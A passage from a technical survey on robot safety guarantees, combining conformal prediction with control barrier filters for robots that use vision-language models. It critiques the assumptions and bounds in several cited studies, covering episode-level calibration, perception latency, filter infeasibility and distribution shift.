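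Suppose the robots in a building produce 30 questions an hour and the person on duty can answer 12. If the robots act on their most probable answer in the other 18 cases, the bound no longer applies, because it covers the whole set and not its most probable member. As a rough guide to how often those answers would be right, the most probable option in the KnowNo kitchen results was right in 62% of all scenarios, which implies that it was right in only about 43–63% of those where the robot asked. Raising α until only 12 questions remain makes the sets smaller, so they omit more real hazards. Enforcing the strictest constraint in the 18 unanswered cases keeps the guarantee, and the only drawback is that the robots make less progress on their tasks.

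The person's time should therefore go to the questions where caution would most hinder the task, such as the one about the mug that has no way around the laptop. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) analysed how software agents should share one person who always answers correctly. They proved that no ranking based on each task alone is always optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on what else is waiting. Their policy, which estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other, had 18–31% lower cost on average than three standard rules for when to ask.

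In their model, an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with other work to do can therefore benefit from asking early. A robot arm could ask about the mug while it is still clearing plates, then withdraw the question if it lifts the mug and finds it light.

Spacing out questions makes them less burdensome but can delay an urgent one. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot's penalty for interrupting is highest just after it has asked something, then falls steadily to a minimum. If a second hazard appears moments after the first question, this rule may delay the question about it. The robot should therefore enforce the strict constraint as soon as it becomes uncertain, and relax it only when an answer arrives.

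## How does a statistical bound combine with the filter's deterministic guarantee?

A robot that keeps the strict constraint while waiting for an answer relies on a statistical guarantee for its constraints and a deterministic guarantee for its filter. Under the right conditions, an engineer can bound the chance of harm by adding the two error rates.

### Adding the error rates

Let C be the event that the estimated safe set lies inside the true one throughout the interval considered, such as one trip down a corridor. If C holds and the filter keeps the robot in the estimated set, the robot is also in the true set. A violation therefore requires either that C fails or that the filter fails while C holds:

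P(violation) ≤ P(not C) + P(filter fails and C holds)

If the filter never fails when C holds, the second term is zero, so a calibration that limits P(not C) to α = 5% also limits violations to 5%. Suppose that on 1% of trips C holds but the robot slides out of the estimated set, perhaps because a wheel slips. The bound is then 6%, whether or not the two kinds of error are independent. Making the filter ten times as reliable would lower the bound only to 5.1%, while halving α would lower it to 3.5%.

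The real violation rate may be well below the bound, as in the tests by Sundarsingh and colleagues, where missions were safe more often than maps were fully correct.

### From a correct label to a large enough region

Label coverage alone does not guarantee C. If the prediction set contains "wet floor" in 95% of scenes, but the region drawn for a correct label is too small in another 4%, P(not C) can reach 9%. Using conformal risk control to limit the expected uncovered area doesn't bound P(not C) either, because the target can be met even if a strip of every puddle is left uncovered.

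The engineer needs a score that measures inclusion directly, such as the radius by which a region must grow to cover the whole hazard. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (Dong, Wu and Fang, 2026) uses a similar score for a simulated robot with a noisy depth sensor. Its program fits an ellipsoid around each obstacle's depth points. The calibration score is the smallest scaling factor at which the ellipsoid contains the points' true positions. With 5,000 cases and a 95% target, the threshold was 1.346, which lengthens each axis by 16%. The filter then treats the enlarged ellipsoids as the obstacles.

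This guarantee applies to one obstacle at a time. With ten obstacles, the chance that all the ellipsoids are large enough could be as low as 50%, or about 60% if the errors are independent. Scoring each calibration scene by its worst obstacle would avoid this loss. The score uses only points that the sensor measured, so the hidden far side of an obstacle may extend beyond its ellipsoid. An obstacle that the sensor missed has no ellipsoid at all.

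C must also hold for the whole interval. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) calibrates a radius around the predicted position of a moving obstacle, separately for each future step. Covering all N steps at once requires an error rate of α/N for each step, which makes the radii larger.

### Errors in the robot's position and motion

The filter's theorem assumes that the robot's position and its response to commands are known. Conformal prediction can bound the errors in estimates of both, which is one way to obtain a figure like the 1% above.

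Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, do this for position and other parts of the robot's state. They record complete runs in which the true state is known and score each run by its largest estimation error at any sampling time. In a new run, the error then stays below the calibrated threshold q at every sampling time with probability at least 1 − α. Between samples, they assume that the error e grows no faster than L·e + w, where L and w are known constants. After a time t, it is therefore at most

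q·exp(Lt) + (w/L)·(exp(Lt) − 1)

The filter keeps the estimated state far enough from every obstacle that the true state is safe for any error up to this size. The rest of the proof is deterministic, so the true state stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose q is 10 centimetres, L is 0.5 per second and w is 0.2 metres per second. The robot needs a margin of about 13 centimetres if it samples its position every tenth of a second, and about 42 centimetres if it samples once a second. The guarantee holds only if L and w are both valid. Jahanshahi and Chen also assume the true safe set is known, so a robot that uses a VLM needs a separate allowance for hazards the VLM misses.

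For errors in the predicted motion, the filter can use a stricter inequality. If r bounds the error in the model's predicted velocity f̂(x, u), the filter requires

∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) ≥ −a·h(x) + ‖∇h(x)‖·r

where a is now a constant. The last term reserves enough room for the worst error of size r. An engineer can set r by conformal prediction, using the largest model error in each recorded run as its score. The guarantee then depends on how the robot moved in those runs.

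### The filter changes where the robot goes

A filter that changes the plan as little as possible often leaves the robot at the edge of the estimated safe set, where a small error matters most. Suppose the constraints are right at 97% of positions in the middle of corridors and 77% of positions beside keep-out regions. If a tenth of the calibration positions are beside keep-out regions, overall coverage is 95%, but a robot that spends half its time beside them has coverage of only 87%.

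Optimisers that rely on learned constraints have the same problem. Their solutions often violate the true constraints, as Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*. An optimiser selects the best option that the learned constraints allow, and some options look good only because the learned constraints are wrong about them. Under a conditional independence assumption, the paper's conformal method ensures that the chosen solution satisfies the true constraints with probability at least 1 − α.

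*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which a conformal margin makes a safe robot unsafe. The robot has one coordinate x, which could be its distance from a wet patch, and is safe while x ≥ 0. The model predicts that a command u changes x at the rate u, but the real rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction backwards.

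Suppose the engineer records ten-second runs with the constant command −0.1, starting at random positions between 0 and 1. The robot moves away from the patch in every run, and the 95% bound on the model's error is about 0.63. With r set to this value, the filter requires a command of at least 0.63 at the edge of the patch. The model predicts that this command will move the robot away, but the command drives the robot into the patch at 0.63 units per second. The model's error under that command is 1.26, twice the calibrated bound, and increasing r would only make the filter require a larger command.

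The guarantee holds if the calibration runs and the new run use the same controller, and that controller enforces the inequality with the r computed from the calibration runs. Jahanshahi and Chen's proof also assumes that calibration and deployment use the same closed loop of estimator, filter and robot. This requirement is circular, because r determines the controller, and the controller determines the errors from which the engineer computes r. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this circularity by updating the controller in small steps.

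For a VLM, the engineer should collect calibration images while the filter is running. Images collected while a person steers the robot down the middle of the corridor would contain few of the close and oblique views that the robot gets when it passes a sign with the filter running.

### Constraints that arrive too late

A correct constraint can appear after the robot has already entered the region it covers. The hospital robot of Ravichandran and colleagues needed about 5.2 seconds to turn an image into a map update, during which it could travel 1.8 metres. If queries run back to back, a hazard that comes into view just after the camera takes an image is not captured until the next one, and the robot may travel 3.3 metres before the map changes. That is soon enough for a sign first seen at 7 metres, provided the model's first answer is right, but too late for water spilled 2 metres ahead.

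Until the constraint arrives, the estimated safe set includes the water, so C has already failed. The engineer therefore has to count late answers as errors when she calibrates. If the VLM never finds 4% of hazards and finds another 3% too late, P(not C) is 7%, but scoring only the final answers would give an error rate of 4%.

Once the region appears, the filter drives the robot out gradually, which limits how long the violation lasts but doesn't prevent it. With a = 0.25, a robot half a metre inside must move toward the edge at 12.5 centimetres per second or more, and this minimum falls as the robot gets closer. At the minimum speed, the robot takes 6.4 seconds to come within 10 centimetres of the edge.

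To prevent it, the robot can treat floor as unsafe until the VLM has assessed it, and drive slowly enough to stop before the edge of the assessed area. A slow answer then delays the robot without exposing it to a stationary hazard. This rule does not protect against hazards that appear or move after the camera takes the image. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 5.3 metres in the 4.4 seconds the VLM takes to answer.

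A margin wide enough for all such movement would block most corridors. As a compromise, the margin can grow as the VLM's answer ages. Suppose the robot needs 0.3 metres of clearance from a harmless object and 1 metre from a person. After the VLM answers "object", the robot assigns a 10% probability to "person" and uses a margin of 0.37 metres. Without a new answer, this probability rises toward a cautious 80% with a time constant of 5 seconds. After 4.4 seconds it is 51%, and the margin is 0.66 metres.

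The robot must measure age from when the camera took the image. If it measures from when the answer arrives, it will use a margin of 0.37 metres when the image is already 4.4 seconds old and the margin should be 0.66 metres. Even if age is measured correctly, the growing margin has no known error rate, because the engineer chose the probabilities and the time constant. She would have to measure how often the resulting region contains the hazard. The region may also grow to reach a robot that was legally beside it, which creates another late constraint.

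### When no action is allowed

Several constraints can together rule out every action. Under the basic inequality, a slow robot outside all the regions can still stop if the hazards are stationary, but the stricter version rules out stopping near the edge of a region. If h is the distance to the region, standing still satisfies the stricter inequality only when a·h ≥ r. With a = 0.25 and r = 0.1 metres per second, the robot must be at least 0.4 metres away to stand still.

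If the robot is in a gap between two keep-out regions and comes within 0.4 metres of one, it must move away, which brings it closer to the other. Adding the two inequalities shows that the filter has a solution only if the gap is at least 2r/a wide, or 0.8 metres here. Enlarging the regions narrows the gap, and allowing for more motion error increases the width the filter needs.

One response is to add slack, which lets the filter break a constraint for a penalty, so that it always finds an action. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) notes that the safety guarantee can then fail, because the slack may let h fall below zero. If the slack lets h fall up to 0.05 metres per second faster than the inequality permits, with a = 0.25, the robot can end up 0.2 metres inside the region. The engineer can restore the guarantee by widening the region by 0.2 metres, but only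 if she can prove that the slack never exceeds 0.05 metres per second.

Braking preserves the guarantee if the robot can stop before it reaches the hazard and the hazard can't move toward it. The filter has to start braking earlier for a fast or heavy robot. A backup controller, such as one that retraces the robot's path, preserves the guarantee if its whole route stays inside the estimated safe set and the filter switches to it in time. A new constraint may make part of that route unsafe. Any failure to brake or escape while C holds adds to the second term of the bound.

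An additional constraint can help the filter avoid such dead ends. Dong and colleagues calculate the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set of permitted actions and require its volume to stay above zero. Only this volume constraint has slack, so the filter never relaxes the required clearance from obstacles. Their theorem applies while the slack stays below a fixed limit, which was 0.011 in their simulations. The robot reached its goal safely in 96.1% of trials, compared with 94.6% without the volume constraint and 90.7% with it but without the conformal enlargement.

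### A margin inside the barrier condition

Dong and colleagues enlarge the obstacles, whereas *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) puts the margin into the filter's inequality. The robot moves among pedestrians and has to predict what they will do. Let B be the amount by which an action satisfies the inequality, given what the pedestrians really do, and let B̂ be the robot's prediction of B. The true requirement is B ≥ 0, and the filter enforces B̂ ≥ λ, where λ is the margin.

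Conformal risk control chooses λ so that the prediction error exceeds λ by at most α on average. Limiting how often the filter allows an unsafe action requires a bound on probability, which Markov's inequality provides. The excess is greater than α/γ with probability at most γ, so the theorem requires B̂ to be at least λ + α/γ plus an allowance for calibration data that aren't exchangeable. The next state is then safe with probability at least 1 − γ.

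The extra term, α/γ, can be large. The experiments used α = 0.01, so allowing a 1% failure rate makes the term equal to 1. They defined h as the squared distance to a person minus one, so when the robot and the person are both standing still, the robot would have to stay 1.41 metres away instead of 1 metre, before accounting for λ. The deployed algorithm subtracts only λ and omits α/γ. Gonzales and colleagues relate their choice of α to γ = 0.99, but γ is the allowed failure rate in their theorem, so that value would guarantee safety only 1% of the time.

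In deployment, a small neural network trained on calibrated values of λ predicts λ from the current situation, and the proof does not cover the network's errors. The calibration runs used a filter without the margin, so the robot moved differently in them than in deployment. The results therefore show how well the method works in simulation, but do not confirm the theorem.

| Scenario | Filter | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached goal |
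|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | No margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd | Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd | Adaptive margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
| One person | No margin | 16.0% | 57.0% | 100% |
| One person | Fixed margin | 0% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| One person | Adaptive margin | 2.0% | 15.0% | 78.0% |

The adaptive margin prevented most collisions while usually letting the robot reach its goal, but safety violations remained common. The theorem covers a single time step that starts in a safe state, so the risk can accumulate over a run. Once the robot has come too close to someone, the theorem does not apply until the robot is back in a safe state.

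These designs start from a distance that an engineer can write as a formula. *Probabilistic Safety for Hard-to-Formalize Constraints via Conformal Neural CBFs* (Hirano, Takeishi and Yairi, 2025) combines conformal prediction with a neural-network barrier function for constraints that are hard to write down. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) does the same with a barrier function learned from expert demonstrations, and notes that checking such a function outside its training data remains an open problem. The learned safe set may well include a hazard that no demonstration came near.

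### A strict guarantee with assumptions about perception

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a safety layer for models that turn images and instructions into motor commands. The paper says AEGIS enforces "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees". A VLM names the object most likely to obstruct the robot arm, and a detector finds it in the image. AEGIS then fits an ellipsoid to the object's depth points, and a control barrier function (CBF) keeps the gripper's ellipsoid away from it.

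Their theorem assumes that the safety assessment is accurate and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. These assumptions amount to C, so the theorem proves that the filter works when C holds. The system does not estimate how often C holds.

Across 1,600 simulated episodes, the arm avoided collisions in 77.85% with the layer, compared with 18.69% for the same model without it. The share of completed tasks rose from 50.88% to 68.13%, partly because the arm knocked fewer objects into its path. The arm still hit something in about 22% of episodes. In the runs that Hu and colleagues plotted, h never became negative, so the filter was enforcing its constraints. They attribute the remaining collisions to the VLM naming the wrong object, the detector outlining the wrong area, ellipsoids that were too small, and parts of the arm that the filter ignored.

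Some of these errors follow from the design. The prompt requires exactly one object, so a second obstacle gets no constraint. Before fitting the ellipsoid, the program discards the farthest 20% of the depth points to remove noise, which can also remove part of the obstacle. The ellipsoid around the gripper leaves out the rest of the arm, so the forearm can be touching a bottle in a state that the filter classifies as safe.

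An engineer can bound the collision rate without separating perception errors from filter errors. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) treats each complete run as one calibration case. If k of N runs fail, the chance that a new run fails is at most (k + 1)/(N + 1). AEGIS had about 354 collisions in 1,600 episodes, so the bound is 22.2% for a new episode drawn in the same way. To reduce this bound, the engineer would first have to improve perception. She could ask the VLM for every possible obstacle, model the whole arm and calibrate the size of the ellipsoids, then test the new system on fresh episodes.

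## How does a bound on one query become a bound on a whole episode?

A robot that queries its VLM every 4.37 seconds, the average answer time in the hospital corridor, makes about 137 queries in ten minutes. Suppose each prediction set contains the true answer with a probability of 99%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 137 sets contain it is 0.99¹³⁷, or about 25%. Without independence, the engineer can use the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the queries' error rates. Here that sum is 137%, and a limit above 100% guarantees nothing.

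To bring the total down to 5%, she would have to calibrate each query for an error rate of 0.05/137, or about 0.036%. This takes at least 2,739 labelled cases. Even if she knew the errors were independent, she would still need about 2,670.

### Errors in neighbouring frames

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene. If errors come in runs of ten frames, a ten-minute episode has roughly 14 separate chances of an error instead of 137, and about 87% of episodes have no errors. Dependence can also make errors affect more episodes. Suppose a robot passes a dim doorway once in every ten-minute episode and gets one query wrong there. Coverage is 99.3%, because one query in 137 is wrong, but every episode contains an error.

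Runs of errors also make repeated looks at a hazard less useful, just as shared errors weaken an ensemble. For calibration, 137 frames from one drive count as far fewer than 137 independent cases. The same problem affects the driving monitor of Marques and colleagues, whose images came from only 30 scenarios.

### Scoring an episode by its worst query

Ren and colleagues avoided these problems in KnowNo by calibrating on whole sequences of steps. Applied to hazards, the method gives each calibration episode a single score, the highest nonconformity score of any true answer in it:

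E = max over t of s(xₜ, yₜ)

The engineer computes the threshold q from the episode scores in the usual way, and the robot applies it to every query in a new episode. The worst score is at or below q exactly when all the scores are, so

P(every set in the episode contains the true answer) = P(E ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

The rank argument now applies to episodes, which must be exchangeable. The frames within an episode can depend on each other in any way. The robot doesn't need to see the whole episode in advance, because it can compare each frame's score with q as the frame arrives.

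For a 5% error rate, 19 episodes are enough in principle. If each has 137 queries, the engineer still has to label 2,603 frames, nearly as many as the union bound required, but she can collect them in 19 drives instead of finding 2,739 separate scenes. With so few episodes, the threshold is the highest of all 2,603 scores, so one badly lit frame can set it. To be 99% sure that the threshold she gets covers at least 95% of new episodes, she needs 90 drives.

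As with single scenes, she should calibrate only on drives that contain a hazard. Otherwise, if one drive in ten contains a hazard, a 5% error rate across all drives allows misses on half of the drives with hazards.

KnowNo's calibration sequences assume that the robot took the correct action at every earlier step. In deployment this holds until a prediction set first omits the correct action, because a person picks the correct action whenever the set contains more than one. That omission already counts as a failure, so nothing the robot sees afterwards can weaken the bound. A robot that enforces constraints has no person to return it to the sequence used for calibration, so the engineer has to record the calibration episodes with the filter running and faces the circular problem that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address.

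### Why longer episodes need larger sets

The more scores an episode contains, the higher the worst of them is likely to be. The table shows how this affects false alarms when the robot must catch every view of a hazard in 95% of episodes. It assumes that errors are independent and that scores for hazardous and safe scenes are normally distributed with equal variance.

| Queries with a hazard in view | Coverage needed per query | False alarms in safe scenes, AUROC 0.95 | False alarms in safe scenes, AUROC 0.99 |
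|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 25% | 5% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 42% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 60% | 24% |
| 137 | 99.96% | 85% | 53% |

When errors are correlated, the threshold rises less because the episode has fewer separate chances of a bad score. But even an excellent score becomes hard to use if a hazard is in view for most of a long episode.

A threshold set by the worst step can be very permissive, as in CPNav, the system that searches homes for an object. Chen and colleagues rate each move from 0 to 1 by multiplying the VLM's score for the move by its score for the whole view. With an allowed error rate of 30%, calibration kept every move rated 0.06 or higher. A separate calibration for the real robot allowed a 45% error rate and gave almost the same cutoff, 0.064. The best route to the object often included at least one move that the VLM rated very low, so the threshold could remove only the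 lowest-rated moves.

The guarantee also applies only to episodes like those in the calibration set. If a robot is calibrated on ten-minute drives, an eight-hour shift consists of 48 such drives. At a 5% error rate, the robot could make an error in 2.4 drives per shift on average, and if the drives are independent, it completes a shift without error only 8.5% of the time.

### Worst-step calibration on indoor routes

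*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tested worst-step calibration on simulated robots that follow written directions through a building. The robots moved between panoramic photographs, choosing at each step to go to a neighbouring viewpoint or stop. The tests covered six combinations of four navigation models and two collections of instructions, R2R and REVERIE.

Their method also adjusts each score to the model's confidence at that step. If p_max is the probability of the model's favourite action, the adjusted score is

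s(x, a) / (2 − p_max)

Dividing s by a larger number when the model is unsure lets more actions into the set. Suppose s is one minus an action's probability and the threshold is 0.5. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.9, another action would need at least 0.45 to enter, but only 0.1 remains, so the set contains just the most likely action. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.4, any action with at least 0.2 enters. The researchers also trained a small network to choose the adjustment, but it produced larger sets with no consistent gain in coverage.

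For comparison, they pooled the steps of all calibration episodes and treated each step as a separate case. They calibrated on buildings that the navigation models had seen in training and tested on new ones. The table gives results for a 90% target, with one minus the probability as the basic score. Coverage is the share of an episode's steps where the set contained the correct action, averaged over episodes.

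| Model and instructions | Pooled steps: coverage | Actions per set | Worst step: coverage | Actions per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, R2R | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
| HAMT, R2R | 88.3% | 2.4 | 94.3% | 3.8 |
| VLN-BERT (PREVALENT), R2R | 87.3% | 2.7 | 97.2% | 4.5 |
| VLN-BERT (OSCAR), R2R | 88.6% | 3.1 | 97.1% | 4.5 |
| DUET, REVERIE | 87.1% | 5.3 | 97.5% | 8.8 |
| HAMT, REVERIE | 92.9% | 4.3 | 99.0% | 5.3 |

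Across three scores and three targets, pooling missed the step target in 45 of 54 cases, while worst-step calibration met it in all 54. Two of the scores assign zero to the model's top-ranked action. With pooling and a 70% target, that action was correct so often in the calibration buildings that the threshold also fell to zero for DUET and HAMT on R2R. Every set then contained only the top-ranked action, so the conformal step had no effect on the robot.

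Meeting the step target is much easier than covering a whole route. On a seven-step route with independent errors, 96.5% coverage per step would fully cover only 78% of routes. Feliren and colleagues checked whole-route coverage separately. When they randomly split episodes from the same pool 300 times, average coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of the target, as the theorem predicts. In the new buildings, whole-route coverage fell below the target for five of the six combinations. The figures in the table therefore don't show that the whole-route guarantee held in the new buildings.

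In another simulation, the robot could ask for help when its prediction set was too large, and the simulator supplied the correct action. Without help, DUET reached its goal in 71.2% of episodes. Asking whenever the set had more than 15 actions raised this to 76.9%, and the robot asked at 6.4% of decisions. With a threshold of eight actions, it succeeded in 91.1% of episodes and asked at 32.3% of decisions. Asking whenever the set had more than one action raised success to 98.8%, but the robot asked at 68.7% of decisions. The coverage theorem doesn't apply to these assisted routes, because each answer changes what the robot sees next.

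### Counting looks at a hazard

Worst-step calibration requires every query to be right, which is more than some robots need. A robot that builds a map can miss a wet-floor sign at first and still avoid the wet floor if it detects the sign before getting there. The guarantee for CORE, the system in the hospital corridor, relies on this.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor area. In six tasks the planner's route would have broken a safety rule, such as by passing between traffic cones or within a metre of a working forklift, and in six others its route was safe. They ran each task five times from random starting positions. They compared CORE with versions that received the correct rules in advance, wrote rules before the run without seeing the scene, or only avoided obstacles. On the real robot, they ran three tasks of each kind, five times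 each.

| System | Safe routes completed | Violations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| CORE, simulated | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Correct rules in advance, simulated | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Rules written without images, simulated | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only, simulated | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| CORE, real robot | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Obstacle avoidance only, real robot | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

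Nearly all the benefit came from looking at the scene. Rules written in advance worked only for obvious cases such as prominent hazard signs.

The researchers chose the VLM by testing five models on 100 images from their experimental setup. The last two columns below show how many answers each model could give while the robot drives 4 metres at top speed, and how often all of those answers would miss a hazard if their errors were independent.

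| Model | Safe regions correct | Unsafe regions correct | Time per answer | Answers in 4 m | All answers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 67% | 2.2 s | 5 | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91% | 85% | 4.1 s | 2 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 77% | 73% | 26.6 s | 0 | no answer in time |
| Llava 34B | 49% | 56% | 6.0 s | 1 | 44% |
| Llava 13B | 0% | 0% | 2.7 s | 4 | 100% |

Llava 13B never produced output in the required format. The choice between the two Gemma models depends on how each model's errors are correlated. The smaller one looks safer if every answer is an independent attempt. If each model always fails on the same scenes, the larger one looks safer, because it misses 15% of hazards and the smaller one misses 33%. Ravichandran and colleagues chose the larger model and left the trade-off between speed and accuracy to future work.

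The prompt also affected accuracy. Without instructions on when to use each spatial operator, the larger Gemma model's accuracy on unsafe regions fell from 85% to 80%. Without written reasoning before the answer, accuracy fell to 77% on unsafe regions and from 91% to 61% on safe regions.

### The 90% certificate

The guarantee starts from a detection function, a lower bound on the probability that one new observation reveals a hazard at a given distance. Ravichandran and colleagues set this bound at 75%, below the measured rate of 85%, to allow for sampling error, and let it decline very slightly with distance. They then considered a robot driving at top speed straight toward a hazard 4 metres away, with time for three observations.

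Let r be the distance to the nearest undetected hazard. The theorem uses the quantity

D = c/(r + ℓ)

where c and ℓ are positive constants. With the values in the paper, c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1 metres, D is 0.24 at a distance of 4 metres, 0.91 at 1 metre and 10 on contact. The robot must gather enough observations to keep the expected value of D at or below c(δ − γ)/ℓ. Here δ is the total risk allowed, and γ is a share of it set aside for scenes in which the VLM can't detect the hazard at all. The theorem concludes that the robot will ever enter an unsafe region with probability at most δ.

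For δ = 10% and γ = 0, the limit on the expected value of D is 1. If D is at most 1 on average, Markov's inequality implies that it can equal 10 at most 10% of the time. The smallest risk the method can certify is the probability that every observation misses the hazard. With three independent observations that each detect the hazard 75% of the time, that probability is 0.25³, or 1.6%, so certifying a 10% risk seems easily achievable.

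### A bound at each moment is not a bound over time

Markov's inequality bounds the risk at one moment, but the theorem covers the whole trajectory, so the proof uses Ville's inequality. This inequality applies to a non-negative supermartingale, which is a non-negative quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its current value. If the quantity starts at M₀, the probability that it ever reaches M₀/α is at most α.

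*SCARCE* (2026) gives a short proof that the process ever reaches M₀/α with probability at most α. The proof stops the process when it first reaches that level, or at a fixed end time if it hasn't by then. Because the process is a supermartingale, its expected value at that stopping point is at most M₀. Each run that reached the level contributes at least M₀/α to this average, so such runs make up at most a share α of the total. Letting the end time go to infinity extends the bound to the whole process. The proof requires the expectation to stay bounded at a stopping time that depends on the run, which a bound at every fixed time doesn't ensure.

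For example, a robot might pass 20 hazards with an independent 9% chance of missing each one. Whenever it detects the hazard in front of it, the nearest undetected one is at least 10 metres away. The expected value of D at each hazard is then at most 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 0.1, or about 0.99, below the limit of 1. But the robot drives into at least one hazard in 85% of episodes.

D isn't a supermartingale in this example because it falls to about 0.1 after each safe passage and its expected value then climbs back to 0.99 at the next hazard. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the supermartingale condition may fail when D is low, but they say D is then an e-process, a more general kind of process that also satisfies Ville's inequality. The bound on an e-process's expected value must hold at every stopping time (*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, 2026).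 Equivalently, the e-process must stay below a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one (*A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes*, 2022). If the robot in the example stops at the first hazard it misses, or at the end if it misses none, the expected value of D is then at least 8.5. So a limit of 1 at each hazard does not make D an e-process.

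*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a similar mistake in experiments, where a scientist recalculates a p-value after each participant and stops as soon as it falls below 5%. When there is no effect, each p-value has a 5% chance of being that low, but in typical cases the scientist will eventually get a p-value below 5%.

The stated condition therefore supports a 10% risk for one approach to one hazard, if the detection function is right. For a whole route, the engineer can divide the risk among the hazards. Six hazards at 1.6% each use up about 9.4%. She could also apply Ville's inequality to the probability, given events so far, that the robot will enter an undetected hazard before the episode ends. That probability is a martingale, but it starts at the combined risk of all the hazards on the route, so she still has to work out that total.

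### What 100 images can show

If the 100 images were independent scenes with one hazard each, 85 correct answers would support a detection rate of at least 75% with about 99% confidence. If the images instead showed ten scenes from ten views each, and the model got all or none of each scene's views right, even getting nine scenes right would support a rate of only about 50% at the same confidence.

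The certificate also depends on how errors repeat within an episode, which can't be measured from single images. In the main text, Ravichandran and colleagues reserve a third of the total risk for scenes where detection always fails, but in the appendix calculation they set this share to zero. They call setting it to zero "not conservative" and give the alternative, in which the VLM always fails in 25% of scenes and always succeeds in the rest. The guarantee then falls from 90% to 75% of trajectories.

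The calculation also assumes about 3 seconds per answer, but the measured average is 4.37 seconds, which allows only two answers in 4 metres. If each answer independently has a 75% chance of success, both miss 6.3% of the time, which is still below 10%. The calculation places the observations within 4 metres of the hazard, but the program discards depth readings closer than 3 metres, so three observations are plausible only if the 4 metres run from 7 to 3 metres away.

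The way the map combines answers is a more serious problem. The calculation treats one detection as enough, but the map counts a cell as safe if at least half of its points are labeled safe. If each answer adds the same number of points, two of the three answers must detect the hazard for the map to mark the cell unsafe. If the answers are independent and each detects the hazard 75% of the time, the map misses it 15.6% of the time, above the certified 10%. Closer views may add more points and give later answers more weight, so the true figure could be lower.

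Ravichandran and colleagues present the simulated results as empirical support for the certificate. The robot avoided the violation in 28 of 30 runs (93%), but the 95% confidence interval is 78% to 99%. With two failures, they would have needed 61 runs to show a rate above 90% with 95% confidence. The runs also repeated only six tasks, each built around one kind of violation, so they provide little evidence about routes with many hazards.

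On the real robot, 13 of 15 runs (87%) had no violations, with an interval from 60% to 98%. This is compatible with the certificate, but both violations came from misplaced constraints or faulty detections. The detection function measures only the VLM's answers, so it leaves out these errors.

The function also uses the same average detection rate for every frame, and Ravichandran and colleagues list the lack of per-frame uncertainty as a limitation. In a dim corridor the true rate might be 40%, which would leave a 22% chance that three independent looks all miss. A robot that could recognise such frames could slow down and take more looks.

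An engineer can avoid most of these assumptions by testing the whole system on complete approaches to hazards, much as she could bound AEGIS's collision rate from complete runs. If the map marks the hazard in time in all 29 independent approaches, she can be 95% confident that it would fail to do so in fewer than 10% of similar approaches.

### Three promises about time

A "95% guarantee" can apply to whole episodes, to a long-run average or to each step. Over 100 ten-minute episodes with 137 queries each (13,700 queries in total), all three versions allow about 685 wrong answers on average, but they differ in where those errors can occur.

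Worst-step calibration guarantees no errors in 95% of episodes, so errors are confined to about five episodes in every hundred, though the robot may be wrong throughout those five. This guarantee suits hazards like an open hatch, where a single miss is unacceptable. Feliren and colleagues prove that it also implies average step coverage of at least 95%.

A guarantee on the long-run average, like CoSMO's, doesn't restrict when the same 685 errors occur. They could all fall in one 50-minute stretch, or several could occur in every episode. Such a guarantee may be good enough for scuffs on a rug, where the harm adds up gradually.

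A 5% bound on risk at each step prevents errors from concentrating at one point in the episode, such as the last minute, but every episode can still contain errors. The 5% is again an average over episodes. Separate thresholds for groups of situations, as in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), make the bound more specific, but the risk still accumulates over the steps.

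CORE's theorem is stated as a limit on risk over the whole trajectory, but its condition limits the risk only at each moment. The two risks are nearly the same for a delivery past a single wet floor. Over a full shift, the risk at each moment can be 9% while the risk for the whole trajectory is 85%.

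## What happens to the bound when the robot leaves the conditions it was calibrated in?

Every bound so far assumes that the new scene or episode is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Moving a delivery robot to another building or giving it a new camera can easily break this assumption. Coverage can then fall well below its target, as it did when Sundarsingh and colleagues changed the trees and the light in their test environments. Even careful attempts to reproduce the original conditions can fail. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites a team that built new test sets for the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Published models' accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet.

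### Frames, drives and buildings

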